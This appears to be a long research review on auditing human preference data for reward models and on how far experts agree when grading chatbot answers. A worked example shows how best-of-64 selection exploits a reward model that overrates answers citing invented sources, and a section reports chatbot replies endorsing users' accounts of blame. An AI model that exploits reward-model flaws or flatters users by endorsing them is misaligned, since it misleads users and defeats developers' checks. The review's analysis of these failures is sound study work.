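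A gain after cleaning also doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong. Another method kept only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity without looking at the labels. On HH-RLHF it won or tied against the uncleaned version 76% of the time, the highest rate, compared with 70.5% for removing the labels a majority disputed. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so AI models both cleaned the data and graded the results. If the committee, the gold model and GPT-4o all favour the same style, cleaning towards that style will look like an improvement even if users wouldn't notice one.

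### Whether accuracy predicts a better model

Training a model for every version of a dataset is expensive, so developers usually measure the reward model's accuracy instead. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut by using reinforcement learning to train a language model against four reward models of about the same size. They then compared the training results with the reward models' accuracy on cleaned HH-RLHF pairs and on the first version of RewardBench. Higher training results (closer to zero) are better.

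| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned HH-RLHF | Accuracy on RewardBench | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 59.2% | −8.5 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 66.0% | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 64.0% | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 74.7% | −7.5 |

Accuracy on the cleaned pairs ranks the four reward models in the same order as the training results. The RewardBench ranking reverses the middle two but has the same best and worst. On the helpfulness prompts, though, training against Pythia-6.9B gave the best result (−7.2, compared with −7.5 for Starling-7B), although Pythia-6.9B was 8 points less accurate on them. Four reward models are too few to establish a correlation, and the training results are reward scores, not human judgements. The experiment supports using accuracy to rule out a bad reward model, but not to choose between two good ones.

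A model's accuracy can also vary widely within one benchmark. On RewardBench, Beaver-7B got 87.4% of the chat pairs right but only 29.6% of the safety pairs. A developer who looked only at the chat score would have expected it to do well on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs, but it matched only a quarter of those labels.

A more basic problem is that accuracy counts every pair equally, while training favors the answers with the highest scores. Suppose 2% of a model's answers cite an invented source, and the reward model scores these above all others but otherwise ranks every pair correctly. It is wrong only when exactly one of the two answers cites an invented source, which happens in about 4% of pairs, so its accuracy is 96%. But if a developer uses it to pick the best of 64 answers, it will pick one with an invented source 73% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 64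 cites one (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). A reward model with 80% accuracy that misranks only answers of nearly equal quality would be much safer to use.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes from the wider literature that high accuracy on pairs like those in the training data does not guarantee a well-aligned model. It also concludes that combining several reward models reduces but does not eliminate the weaknesses that training can exploit.

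### What the missing records prevent

HH-RLHF has only two columns, the chosen conversation and the rejected one, and doesn't show who made each choice. The 20 or so most prolific workers made roughly 6,500 comparisons each, so one careless or unusual worker could account for thousands of disputed labels. Without annotator identities, an auditor has to judge each label separately and can't see whether disputes cluster around a few people, whose work could then be discarded or reweighted.

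The two columns also omit how strongly each worker preferred the chosen reply, although Anthropic asked workers for this. If the disputed labels were mostly weak preferences, an auditor could treat them as near ties. The columns also don't mark any comparison as a repeat by the same worker, so an auditor can't tell whether a worker who contradicts the committee would do so again.

Missing instructions also make labels hard to audit. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the better answer in every pair, but crowdworkers on the harmlessness task had picked only the more harmful reply. If the remaining reply was nonsense, it was still recorded as preferred, and GPT-4 might choose the other one without either choice being a mistake. A careful auditor can allow for this because Anthropic's paper describes the tasks. But Anthropic left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined, so the auditor has no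 written standard for calling such a label an error.

The dataset contains just as little information about the workers' qualifications. Nothing in it shows whether the person who compared two solutions to 23z + 3 = 10 could solve the equation. An auditor who finds a high error rate in mathematics can't tell whether the workers didn't know the answer or didn't bother to check.

### Checks to build in from the start

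The most useful addition would be a grade for each answer as well as the comparison, even if the grade only records whether the answer is acceptable. Chehbouni and colleagues had to read 4,200 conversations to learn how often the preferred answer was bad. Grades would have provided that information for every pair, and Pan and colleagues would not have had to treat a relative label as an absolute one. Annotators also need an option for when both answers fail. Góral and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3.1 let annotators write a better answer when they weren't satisfied with the ones offered, which also gives the model a good example to learn from.

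A developer can measure accuracy during collection by mixing in pairs with a known right answer. These should include confident, well-written errors, since annotators miss those most easily. The developer can then calculate an error rate for each annotator and type of question, and compare it with the verdicts of any committee used later.

For pairs without an answer key, the developer can set aside a random sample for slow review against the written instructions. A sample of about 1,000 pairs would have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with Góral and colleagues' 14. Reviewers should judge both answers without seeing the label, so that the audit can distinguish poor answers from wrong labels.

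Testing a cleaning method also requires a fair comparison. Removing labels changes the dataset's size and mix of prompts, so the developer should train a second model on the original dataset with the same number of pairs removed at random from the same kinds of prompt. Training each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance, and people who took no part in the cleaning should judge the models' answers.

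Almost anyone with enough time can supply the reference verdicts for arithmetic questions, but a question about drug doses needs a reviewer who can recognise a dangerous answer. The developer should record that reviewer's qualifications with the verdict.

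## What expertise adds to a judgement

A reviewer's qualifications tell an auditor less than they seem to, because people use the word "expert" for at least five different things.

| Sense of "expert" | What it means | How a developer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A degree, licence or job title | Read the CV |
| Experience | Years of practice, or many cases seen | Read the CV |
| Accuracy | Verdicts that are usually right | Compare them with an answer key or a later outcome |
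| Consistency | The same verdict on the same case | Repeat some cases |
| Agreement with peers | The same verdicts as colleagues | Give several experts the same cases |

Recruiters usually select for credentials and experience, but the developer wants accuracy. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe expertise as coming from experience and training and leading to superior, reproducible performance. A professional with a licence and twenty years of practice may therefore have expertise in some tasks but not others.

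Experts with strong credentials can still be inconsistent, which makes their judgements less accurate. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that copied the weight the clinician gave to each score. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores and the clinicians did not.

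Agreement with peers is also an uncertain guide. Researchers who study experts at work usually identify them by their reputation among colleagues. This can work when colleagues see the results, as when firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under a different commander. If nobody sees the results, experts may agree only because they had the same training.

### When experience produces skill

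Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein studied people such as firefighters who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. First, the situation must have cues that are regularly connected with the outcome. Second, the professional must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

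Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they watch for infections. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified cues they were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

Routine weather forecasting meets both conditions. Today's weather contains regular signs of tomorrow's, and the forecaster learns the next day whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Hail is rarer, so forecasters probably have fewer chances to learn to predict it.

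A psychotherapist meets the conditions for only part of the job. She can often see within a session how a patient reacts to a remark. But feedback on her long-term judgements is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A patient who stops coming may have recovered or given up, and the therapist may never learn which.

Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked such forecasts for years and found that highly educated, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because large historical developments are too complex to predict far ahead. Better feedback wouldn't help forecasters if the task has no regular patterns to learn.

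An expert's skill can vary between tasks within a single job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. She may not notice the difference, because a wrong intuition can feel as convincing as a right one. A developer who asks experts how sure they are will therefore learn little about their accuracy.

Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. One early 20th-century physician often had hunches that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, which he checked by feeling their tongues. The patients did fall ill, but he had infected them by not washing his hands between examinations.

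The two conditions concern intuition. An expert who looks up a drug dose or runs a program can reach the right answer without relying on it. But the less time a project allows for each answer, the more its labels will depend on intuition.

Grading chatbot answers may not meet the second condition, even if the expert's ordinary work does. A physician learns from patients she can examine and question. When she grades a reply to a worried parent, she sees only text and usually doesn't find out what the parent did next. She can apply what she knows about the illness, but the grading won't teach her which replies parents misunderstand. If her only feedback is how often she matches the other graders, she will learn to match them, whether or not they are right.

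### Measuring expertise without an answer key

The direct way to test an expert is to compare her verdicts with known answers. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that such answers are seldom available where experts work, which is why people need experts in the first place. Weiss and Shanteau proposed a substitute in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that a good judge must treat different cases differently and similar cases alike, and combined the two requirements in a ratio:

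index = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on the same case

To calculate it, a developer has a reviewer score each of several answers at least twice. Discrimination is the variance of her average scores across the answers, multiplied by the number of times she scored each one. Inconsistency is the average variance of her repeated scores for the same answer. The table shows four invented reviewers who each scored three answers twice on a seven-point scale.

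| Reviewer | Dangerous answer | Mediocre answer | Good answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 7 | 37.5 |
| Noncommittal | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 4 | 1 |
| Erratic | 1, 4 | 6, 2 | 4, 7 | 0.8 |
| Backwards | 7, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 1 | 37.5 |

The careful reviewer's average scores are 1.5, 4 and 6.5. Their variance is 6.25, so discrimination is 12.5. Her repeated scores have an average variance of 0.33, and dividing discrimination by this variance gives 37.5.

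The noncommittal reviewer would pass a simple test of consistency, because her repeated scores never differ by more than a point. But she gets a low index because she scores dangerous answers almost the same as good ones. The backwards reviewer gets as high an index as the careful one, since the calculation doesn't use the true quality of the answers. A reviewer who follows an outdated medical guideline or always rewards length can also get a high index.

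The index is therefore better for rejecting reviewers than for deciding which ones to trust. On tasks with known answers, such as mental arithmetic and golf putting, rankings by the index match rankings by accuracy only moderately well. Lee and colleagues (2012) point out that asking people the same or very similar questions repeatedly takes time, and reviewers may remember their earlier answers. Mixing a few cases with known answers into the repeated ones would quickly expose a reviewer whose judgements are backwards.

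### Experts and lay annotators on the same material

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested annotators on answers with deliberate errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions, varying the length, the grammar and the number of factual errors, and then corrected the answers by hand. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

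Annotators compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. It resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, but on a different scale:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The table shows the ratings of two kinds of short answer when annotators judged accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The last row applies the formula to each pair of ratings, with a tie counting as half a win.

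| | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Short, correct answers | 963 | 1040 |
| Short answers with several major errors | 955 | 787 |
| Implied chance that the correct answer wins | 51% | 81% |

The crowdworkers barely distinguished correct answers from seriously wrong ones. The experts usually did, but they had trouble with smaller errors, rating long answers with several minor errors (1044) as highly for accuracy as short answers with none.

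However, these "experts" were 20 people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions, and the researchers had left out questions that needed special knowledge. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowdworkers could submit an answer after 20 seconds. The difference may therefore come from care and reading skill. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' 200 comparisons, so the ratings from those comparisons could easily be off by dozens of points, though probably not by enough to close a gap of 253.

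Translation offers a better test, because professional translators have practised the skill they judge. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6, with the surrounding document in view. The texts came from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Both groups used the same scale, so a difference in method can't explain why their verdicts differed. The table shows some of the Chinese-to-English results, with ranks among ten sets of translations in brackets.

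| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The professionals ranked the two human translations highest. The crowdworkers' favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh, though both groups agreed on which was worst. From English to German, the crowdworkers also ranked two human translations highest, but they placed a third, in which linguists had deliberately paraphrased an existing translation, below two machine systems. The professionals ranked that paraphrase above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

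The professionals also discriminated more, in Weiss and Shanteau's sense. Their average scores for German ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide as the crowdworkers' 4.85 to 5.31. The crowdworkers scored every translation higher than the professionals did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports the same leniency in an earlier comparison involving 11 languages. In that study, crowdworkers also changed very little when asked to correct the machine's text, perhaps because they didn't notice its subtler faults.

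A separate group of professionals marked each error in the translations and labelled it major or minor. A major error usually counted as five points and a minor one as one. This method ranked the translations in nearly the same order as the professionals' 0–6 scores, but it showed the gap between people and machines more clearly. In German, the best human translation averaged 0.75 error points per segment (roughly a sentence), and the best machine translation averaged 2.02.

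Freitag and colleagues treat these error counts as the standard for judging the other methods. Their argument is partly circular, because it uses one group of professionals to confirm another, and translators might favour work by people with their own training. But the translators didn't know which translations came from people, and they had to point to specific errors, so shared taste is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

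The original WMT rankings differed from the professionals' rankings even more. They are weaker evidence about crowdworkers, because for German the WMT raters were researchers and translators, and for Chinese the raters compared each translation with a human reference instead of the source text.

### Empathy and emotional support

Specialists in empathy have fewer clear errors to point to than translators, who can identify a mistranslated word. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and several language models on 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The comparison used 21 questions from four questionnaires, some existing and some new. One question, for example, was how far the supporter validated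 the person's emotions.

The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts, 0.58 among the experts, and 0.60 between the experts and one of the models. When one supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called the reply dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others said the reply validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding.

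Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers may have given the supporter credit for meaning well. This is a mistake if the question is what effect the reply had, but a friend might reasonably read the reply the same way.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice and had GPT-5.6 reply to each in three ways: without special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. They measured how far each reply soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame. A person who feels comforted may have reason to overlook that endorsement.

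Both roles, friend and therapist, made the replies more soothing. The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to agree with the user's explanation of events, and they offered fewer alternative views. AI judges made these measurements, and the researchers checked a sample against ratings by two people from a university counselling programme.

In a separate test, 94 adults without clinical training judged 90 of the replies. They rated the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A majority of the lay raters noticed 18 of 30 instances (60%) of endorsement that both trained raters had identified, even though the questionnaire asked about endorsement directly.

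The 60% rate comes from only 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed only modestly about endorsement (kappa of 0.40). The 30 instances were the ones they agreed on, so a third trained rater might have missed some too. Chi and colleagues did not test this, so we can't tell from the 60% how much of the difference comes from training.

The study also did not measure what happened to people who received such replies. Endorsement might prolong a quarrel, but it might be right for someone whose employer has cheated her. The study does show that helpfulness ratings can miss a difference in content that raters can find when they look for it. A developer who trained only on those ratings would have little reason to prefer one role to the other.

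### The user as judge

People who want comfort might object that a specialist shouldn't tell them whether they received it, and the data from Kumar and colleagues partly support this objection. In one of their four sets of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Most of the questions in this set asked annotators to predict how the person would feel, for example how understood or accepted, so the person's own rating is the closest thing to a correct answer.

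On six of the nine questions, the crowdworkers came closer to the recipients' own ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The experts agreed with one another much better, at about 0.60 on average in this set, so they were fairly reliable but poor at predicting what the recipients reported.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers and the recipients were both just generous raters. Their form of kappa penalises any difference in score level, so two generous raters can show higher agreement than a generous and a strict one, even if the strict one ranks the replies more accurately. Recipients may also have given high ratings out of politeness. Comparing only the rankings would help separate these explanations.

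The objection supports asking users more than it supports the usual practice of asking paid strangers. Crowdworkers have to guess what the user wanted, just as experts do. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study were also onlookers, so their failure to notice endorsement doesn't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have noticed it.

"Useful" also covers both how a reply comes across to the user and whether its advice is sound. In the earlier example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate, one reply mentioned brain tumours and the other said he was surely healthy. He is the best judge of whether the first reply frightened him and whether the second was easy to follow. But he asked because he doesn't know what is wrong, so he can't judge whether it was safe to tell him to sleep more. A doctor can judge that better, and she may also think of a question that neither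 reply included.

| Quality | Who is best placed to judge it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facts and dangerous omissions | An expert in that subject | Her skill may not extend to this kind of case |
| Everyday facts and simple arithmetic | Anyone with enough time and a good source | People in a hurry often don't check |
| Whether the answer meets the request | The user who made it | She may not know what she needs |
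| Clarity | A reader with the user's level of knowledge | A clear answer can be wrong |
| Tone and comfort | The user | A comforting answer can do harm later |
| Patterns such as endorsement | A trained rater with clear definitions | Trained raters also disagree |
| Long-term effects | Nobody, from the text alone | Someone has to follow up with users |

A standard preference label requires one person to judge accuracy, completeness, tone and clarity all at once. Suppose an expert compares a cold but accurate answer with a warm one that contains a small error. Her training helps her find the error, but it gives her no special authority on how to weigh the error against the warmth. A developer can instead ask the expert only about errors and omissions, ask users about tone and clarity, and openly decide how much each judgement counts.

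Someone still has to choose the weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major translation error and chose 5, because it gave stable rankings while still separating the systems. That is a good reason for a translation contest, but a hospital that translates discharge instructions might want a major error to count for much more.

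## How far experts agree with one another

Agreement among experts in the same field can range from nearly total to barely above chance. It is highest when they are given a written description of what a correct answer contains, and lower when they must decide that for themselves.

### Checking work against a written answer

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks. In one published example, an analyst uses maps, elevation data and a property register to find the five council buildings best suited to solar panels. For each task, a professional worked out a model solution and wrote a rubric, and a second person with the same job reviewed the task. The rubrics average 71 pass-or-fail criteria, each stating the expected value, tolerance or property.

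To measure agreement, the researchers took one piece of AI-generated work from each of 50 tasks and had three experts grade it independently. With the criteria weighted by importance, any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 57.6% agreement.

The researchers tested only criteria with a weight of at least 3 out of 5, about half of the full set, to concentrate on facts, numbers and structure. They also removed redundant passes from high-scoring work. This probably removed some easy agreement, so the selection may not have raised the agreement figure much overall.

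The wording of the criteria probably matters more. If a criterion gives the correct total as $4.2 million, the grader only has to find the total and compare it. The expert who wrote the rubric has already decided what the work should contain and which mistakes count. The 99.8% figure shows that other experts can apply those decisions consistently, but not that they would have made the same ones. Testing that would require several experts to write rubrics for the same task independently.

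### Comparing finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked experts a more open question: which of two pieces of work is better? The tasks came from 44 occupations and would take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, graders from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by AI models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour.

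The experts scored 70.8% on agreement, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Random verdicts would score 50% if nobody called ties, and about 56% if wins, losses and ties were equally common. Under those assumptions, the experts' score was between 34% and 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about as often as the experts in GDPval. The two groups judged different material, so the similar rates don't show that expertise adds nothing. The GDPval experts agreed more often when judging weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, the same experts may therefore agree less often without becoming worse at judging.

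Some graders may also have disagreed because they weighed the same strengths differently. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two accountants who notice the same miscalculation and the same attractive slides can still pick different winners. The graders explained their choices in writing, but the agreement figure doesn't separate their reasons for disagreeing.

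### Rating replies to people in distress

Three psychiatrists agreed much less when they rated chatbot replies about mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users and had four AI models reply to each one. The psychiatrists rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

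The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor. The table shows each psychiatrist's average score on four of the factors. A 5 is the best score on every factor, so a 5 for severity of harm means the reply poses no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
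|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and when the user needs professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In an interview afterwards, C explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy.

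The rubric may have contributed to this disagreement, which Jafari and colleagues call a conflict of values that no rewording could resolve. A score of 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A 2 is for a reply with no disclaimer that also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so A and C each had to decide which part of the wording mattered more.

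Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was −0.203 for this factor. A negative value can result from psychiatrists ranking the replies in opposite orders or from one being consistently stricter than another. If one psychiatrist gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another.

The ICCs for harm may also be low because the replies hardly differed in severity of harm, which alone can lower an ICC, just as it can lower kappa. The average scores for severity were all near 4 or above, so most of the replies probably seemed fairly safe.

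The psychiatrists diverged widely on suicide and self-harm. For replies about suicidal thoughts, their scores lay 0.598 points from the panel's average, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm caused more disagreement than any other category, but in their detailed results, disagreement was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations, at 0.602. Each topic had only 36 replies, so the order of the top few is uncertain. Still, seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, topics that made up only a fifth of the set.

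The study shows that trained psychiatrists can disagree this much, even with a rubric and some joint practice. Three people are too few to show how common each of their standards is in psychiatry. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the researchers couldn't check how consistent each one's scores were.

### Sixty thousand judgements by physicians

HealthBench, a 2025 dataset from OpenAI, lets researchers study disagreement among many more experts. It tests how well models handle conversations about health. Each answer has a rubric whose criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can gain points for good advice and lose them for harmful content. An AI judge can decide which criteria an answer meets. To check such judges, physicians made the same yes-or-no decisions for 34 general criteria, on subjects such as emergency referrals and seeking missing context.

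*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. It defines a case as one answer judged on one criterion, which gives 29,511 cases. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was therefore a little under 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though they were answering yes-or-no questions about written criteria.

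Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the verdicts came from. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the verdicts have a variance of about 0.18. The researchers fitted a model in which each verdict depends on

overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's difficulty + remainder

and estimated how much of the variance belongs to each part.

| Source | Variance | Share |
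|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. The variance between physicians is 0.0043, which is a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark a criterion as met about 7 percentage points less often. The criteria differ more, with a standard deviation of about 17 points.

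The remaining 81.8% includes differences between individual cases, so it doesn't measure how much physicians disagree. Suppose one answer tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and another tells him to lie down. Every physician agrees that the first meets a criterion about emergency referrals and the second doesn't. The model has no term for the individual case, so it counts the difference between these two verdicts in the remainder, even though the physicians agree on both.

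The rate at which physicians disagree gives a rough idea of how much of the remaining 81.8% of the variance comes from disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.11, or 61% of the total. Differences in physicians' general leniency account for 2.4 points of that, so disagreement can make up at most about 59 of the 81.8 points. The other 23 or so must reflect differences between answers that physicians agreed on. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute all 81.8 points to noise in physicians' judgement, which overstates the disagreement.

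No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own judgments. Even specialists can often contradict their earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined the same breast biopsies. When the samples had abnormal cells that weren't cancerous, the pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

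Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, and found no such effect. This is weak evidence, because HealthBench doesn't disclose the physicians' specialties. The researchers had to infer them from the subjects of the cases each physician judged, using an AI model's classification of those subjects.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

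HealthBench can also be used to test whether physicians disagree because medicine is uncertain. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the prompts by kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would help, for example when the user leaves out a symptom or phrases the question ambiguously. It is irreducible if the medical answer is unsettled even with all the facts. The table shows how often physicians disagreed about the answers to prompts with each label.

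| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty raised the rate of disagreement from 13.2% to 28.0%. This multiplied the odds of disagreement (the probability of disagreement divided by the probability of agreement) by 2.55, from 0.15 to 0.39. Irreducible uncertainty multiplied the odds by only 1.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Physicians also disagreed more often when a separate label marked the prompt as lacking enough context (35.3% of cases) than when it marked the context as sufficient (25.8%).

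Physicians don't disagree about an answer just because the medicine is unsettled, since they are judging the answer rather than the medical question. Two physicians who favour different treatments can agree that an answer should say the evidence is mixed. They can disagree when the user hasn't given his age or the medicines he takes, because one may assume a healthy adult and the other a frail patient, and the same advice can be fine for the first and careless for the second.

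The comparison doesn't prove that missing information caused the disagreement, because nobody supplied the information and asked the experts again. Prompts with missing details may also involve criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the answer asks the right follow-up question, and the analysis didn't account for this.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. This low figure mostly means that the labels can't predict which individual cases will cause a dispute. The practical effect might be larger than it suggests. Across all the cases in the table, physicians disagreed 19.2% of the time. If added context brought the last group's rate down to the first group's, the overall rate would fall to about 13.3%, nearly a third fewer disputes.

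### Different philosophies or too little information

Jafari and colleagues conclude from interviews that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible philosophies. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and development, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. If so, the panel's average score reflects a standard that none of its members holds.

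The steady differences in their scores support part of this account. C was much stricter than A on boundaries and empathy throughout, which careless errors wouldn't produce. But C's scores for harm don't fit Jafari and colleagues' explanation that C saw the replies as more harmful and less adequate. A high score on their rubric means less harm, so C rated the replies as less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, while also rating them the least empathetic. The interviews also took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have described their approach more neatly than they had applied it.

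In HealthBench, physicians' lasting personal standards seem to explain only a minority of their disagreement. General leniency accounts for 2.4% of the variance, but a physician may also be stricter than others about emergencies and more lenient about disclaimers. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this variation between criteria, the criterion's share of the variance halved, which suggests that personal standards for particular criteria account for about 8%. Together with leniency, that would be about a sixth of the disagreement. The remainder would still include any standards that physicians apply only to certain patients or situations.

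Both the psychiatrists' comments and HealthBench support the idea that experts disagree partly because they lack information. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, without the history, manner or circumstances they would learn about when seeing a patient. Psychiatrist B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Psychiatrist A noted that reassurance might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

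More information wouldn't remove all disagreement. GDPval's graders often disagreed even though they had the reference files and over an hour for each comparison, and considered 89% of the tasks well specified. Some of these disagreements were probably over pieces of work that were about equally good, and others may have come from different priorities.

The two explanations, missing information and different values, also overlap. C wanted an explicit disclaimer partly because a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom they might consult. Much of C's philosophy was therefore a rule for handling missing information. A lacked the same information but chose a more permissive rule. To test which explanation matters more, the same psychiatrists could score the same replies again with a full description of each user. If their scores converged, missing information would explain much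 of the dispute. If C still marked down every reply without a disclaimer, different values would be the better explanation.

Until someone runs such a test, missing information has better support as a cause of disagreement that developers can act on, because the HealthBench comparison covers thousands of cases and the interviews cover three people. The psychiatrists' study still shows that one member of a small panel can have a standard sharply different from the others', so that the panel's average depends on who was hired.

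### What the remedies cost

Each way of dealing with disagreement among experts uses time that could have gone into judging more answers, or narrows what the verdicts cover.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Cost in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More raters | Random errors and close calls | Fewer answers for the same money |
| Adjudication | Slips and unclear instructions | Errors that both experts share go unreviewed |
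| Added context | Experts who imagine different users | The verdict applies only to the user described |
| Narrower criteria | Facts that an expert can check one by one | Omissions and the overall effect drop out |
| Keeping all verdicts | Lasting differences in standards | Several verdicts per answer, with no final label |

The value of more raters depends on how reliable each one is. For a panel of k raters,

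reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With three psychiatrists, this gives 0.56 for active listening and 0.22 for boundaries. Reaching 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues class as excellent, would take 8 psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. Their study collected 1,080 psychiatrist ratings, three for each of 360 replies. The same number of ratings would have covered 135 replies with 8 psychiatrists each, or 33 replies with 32 each. The average would be stable, but it would still be a compromise between people who want an explicit disclaimer and people who don't.

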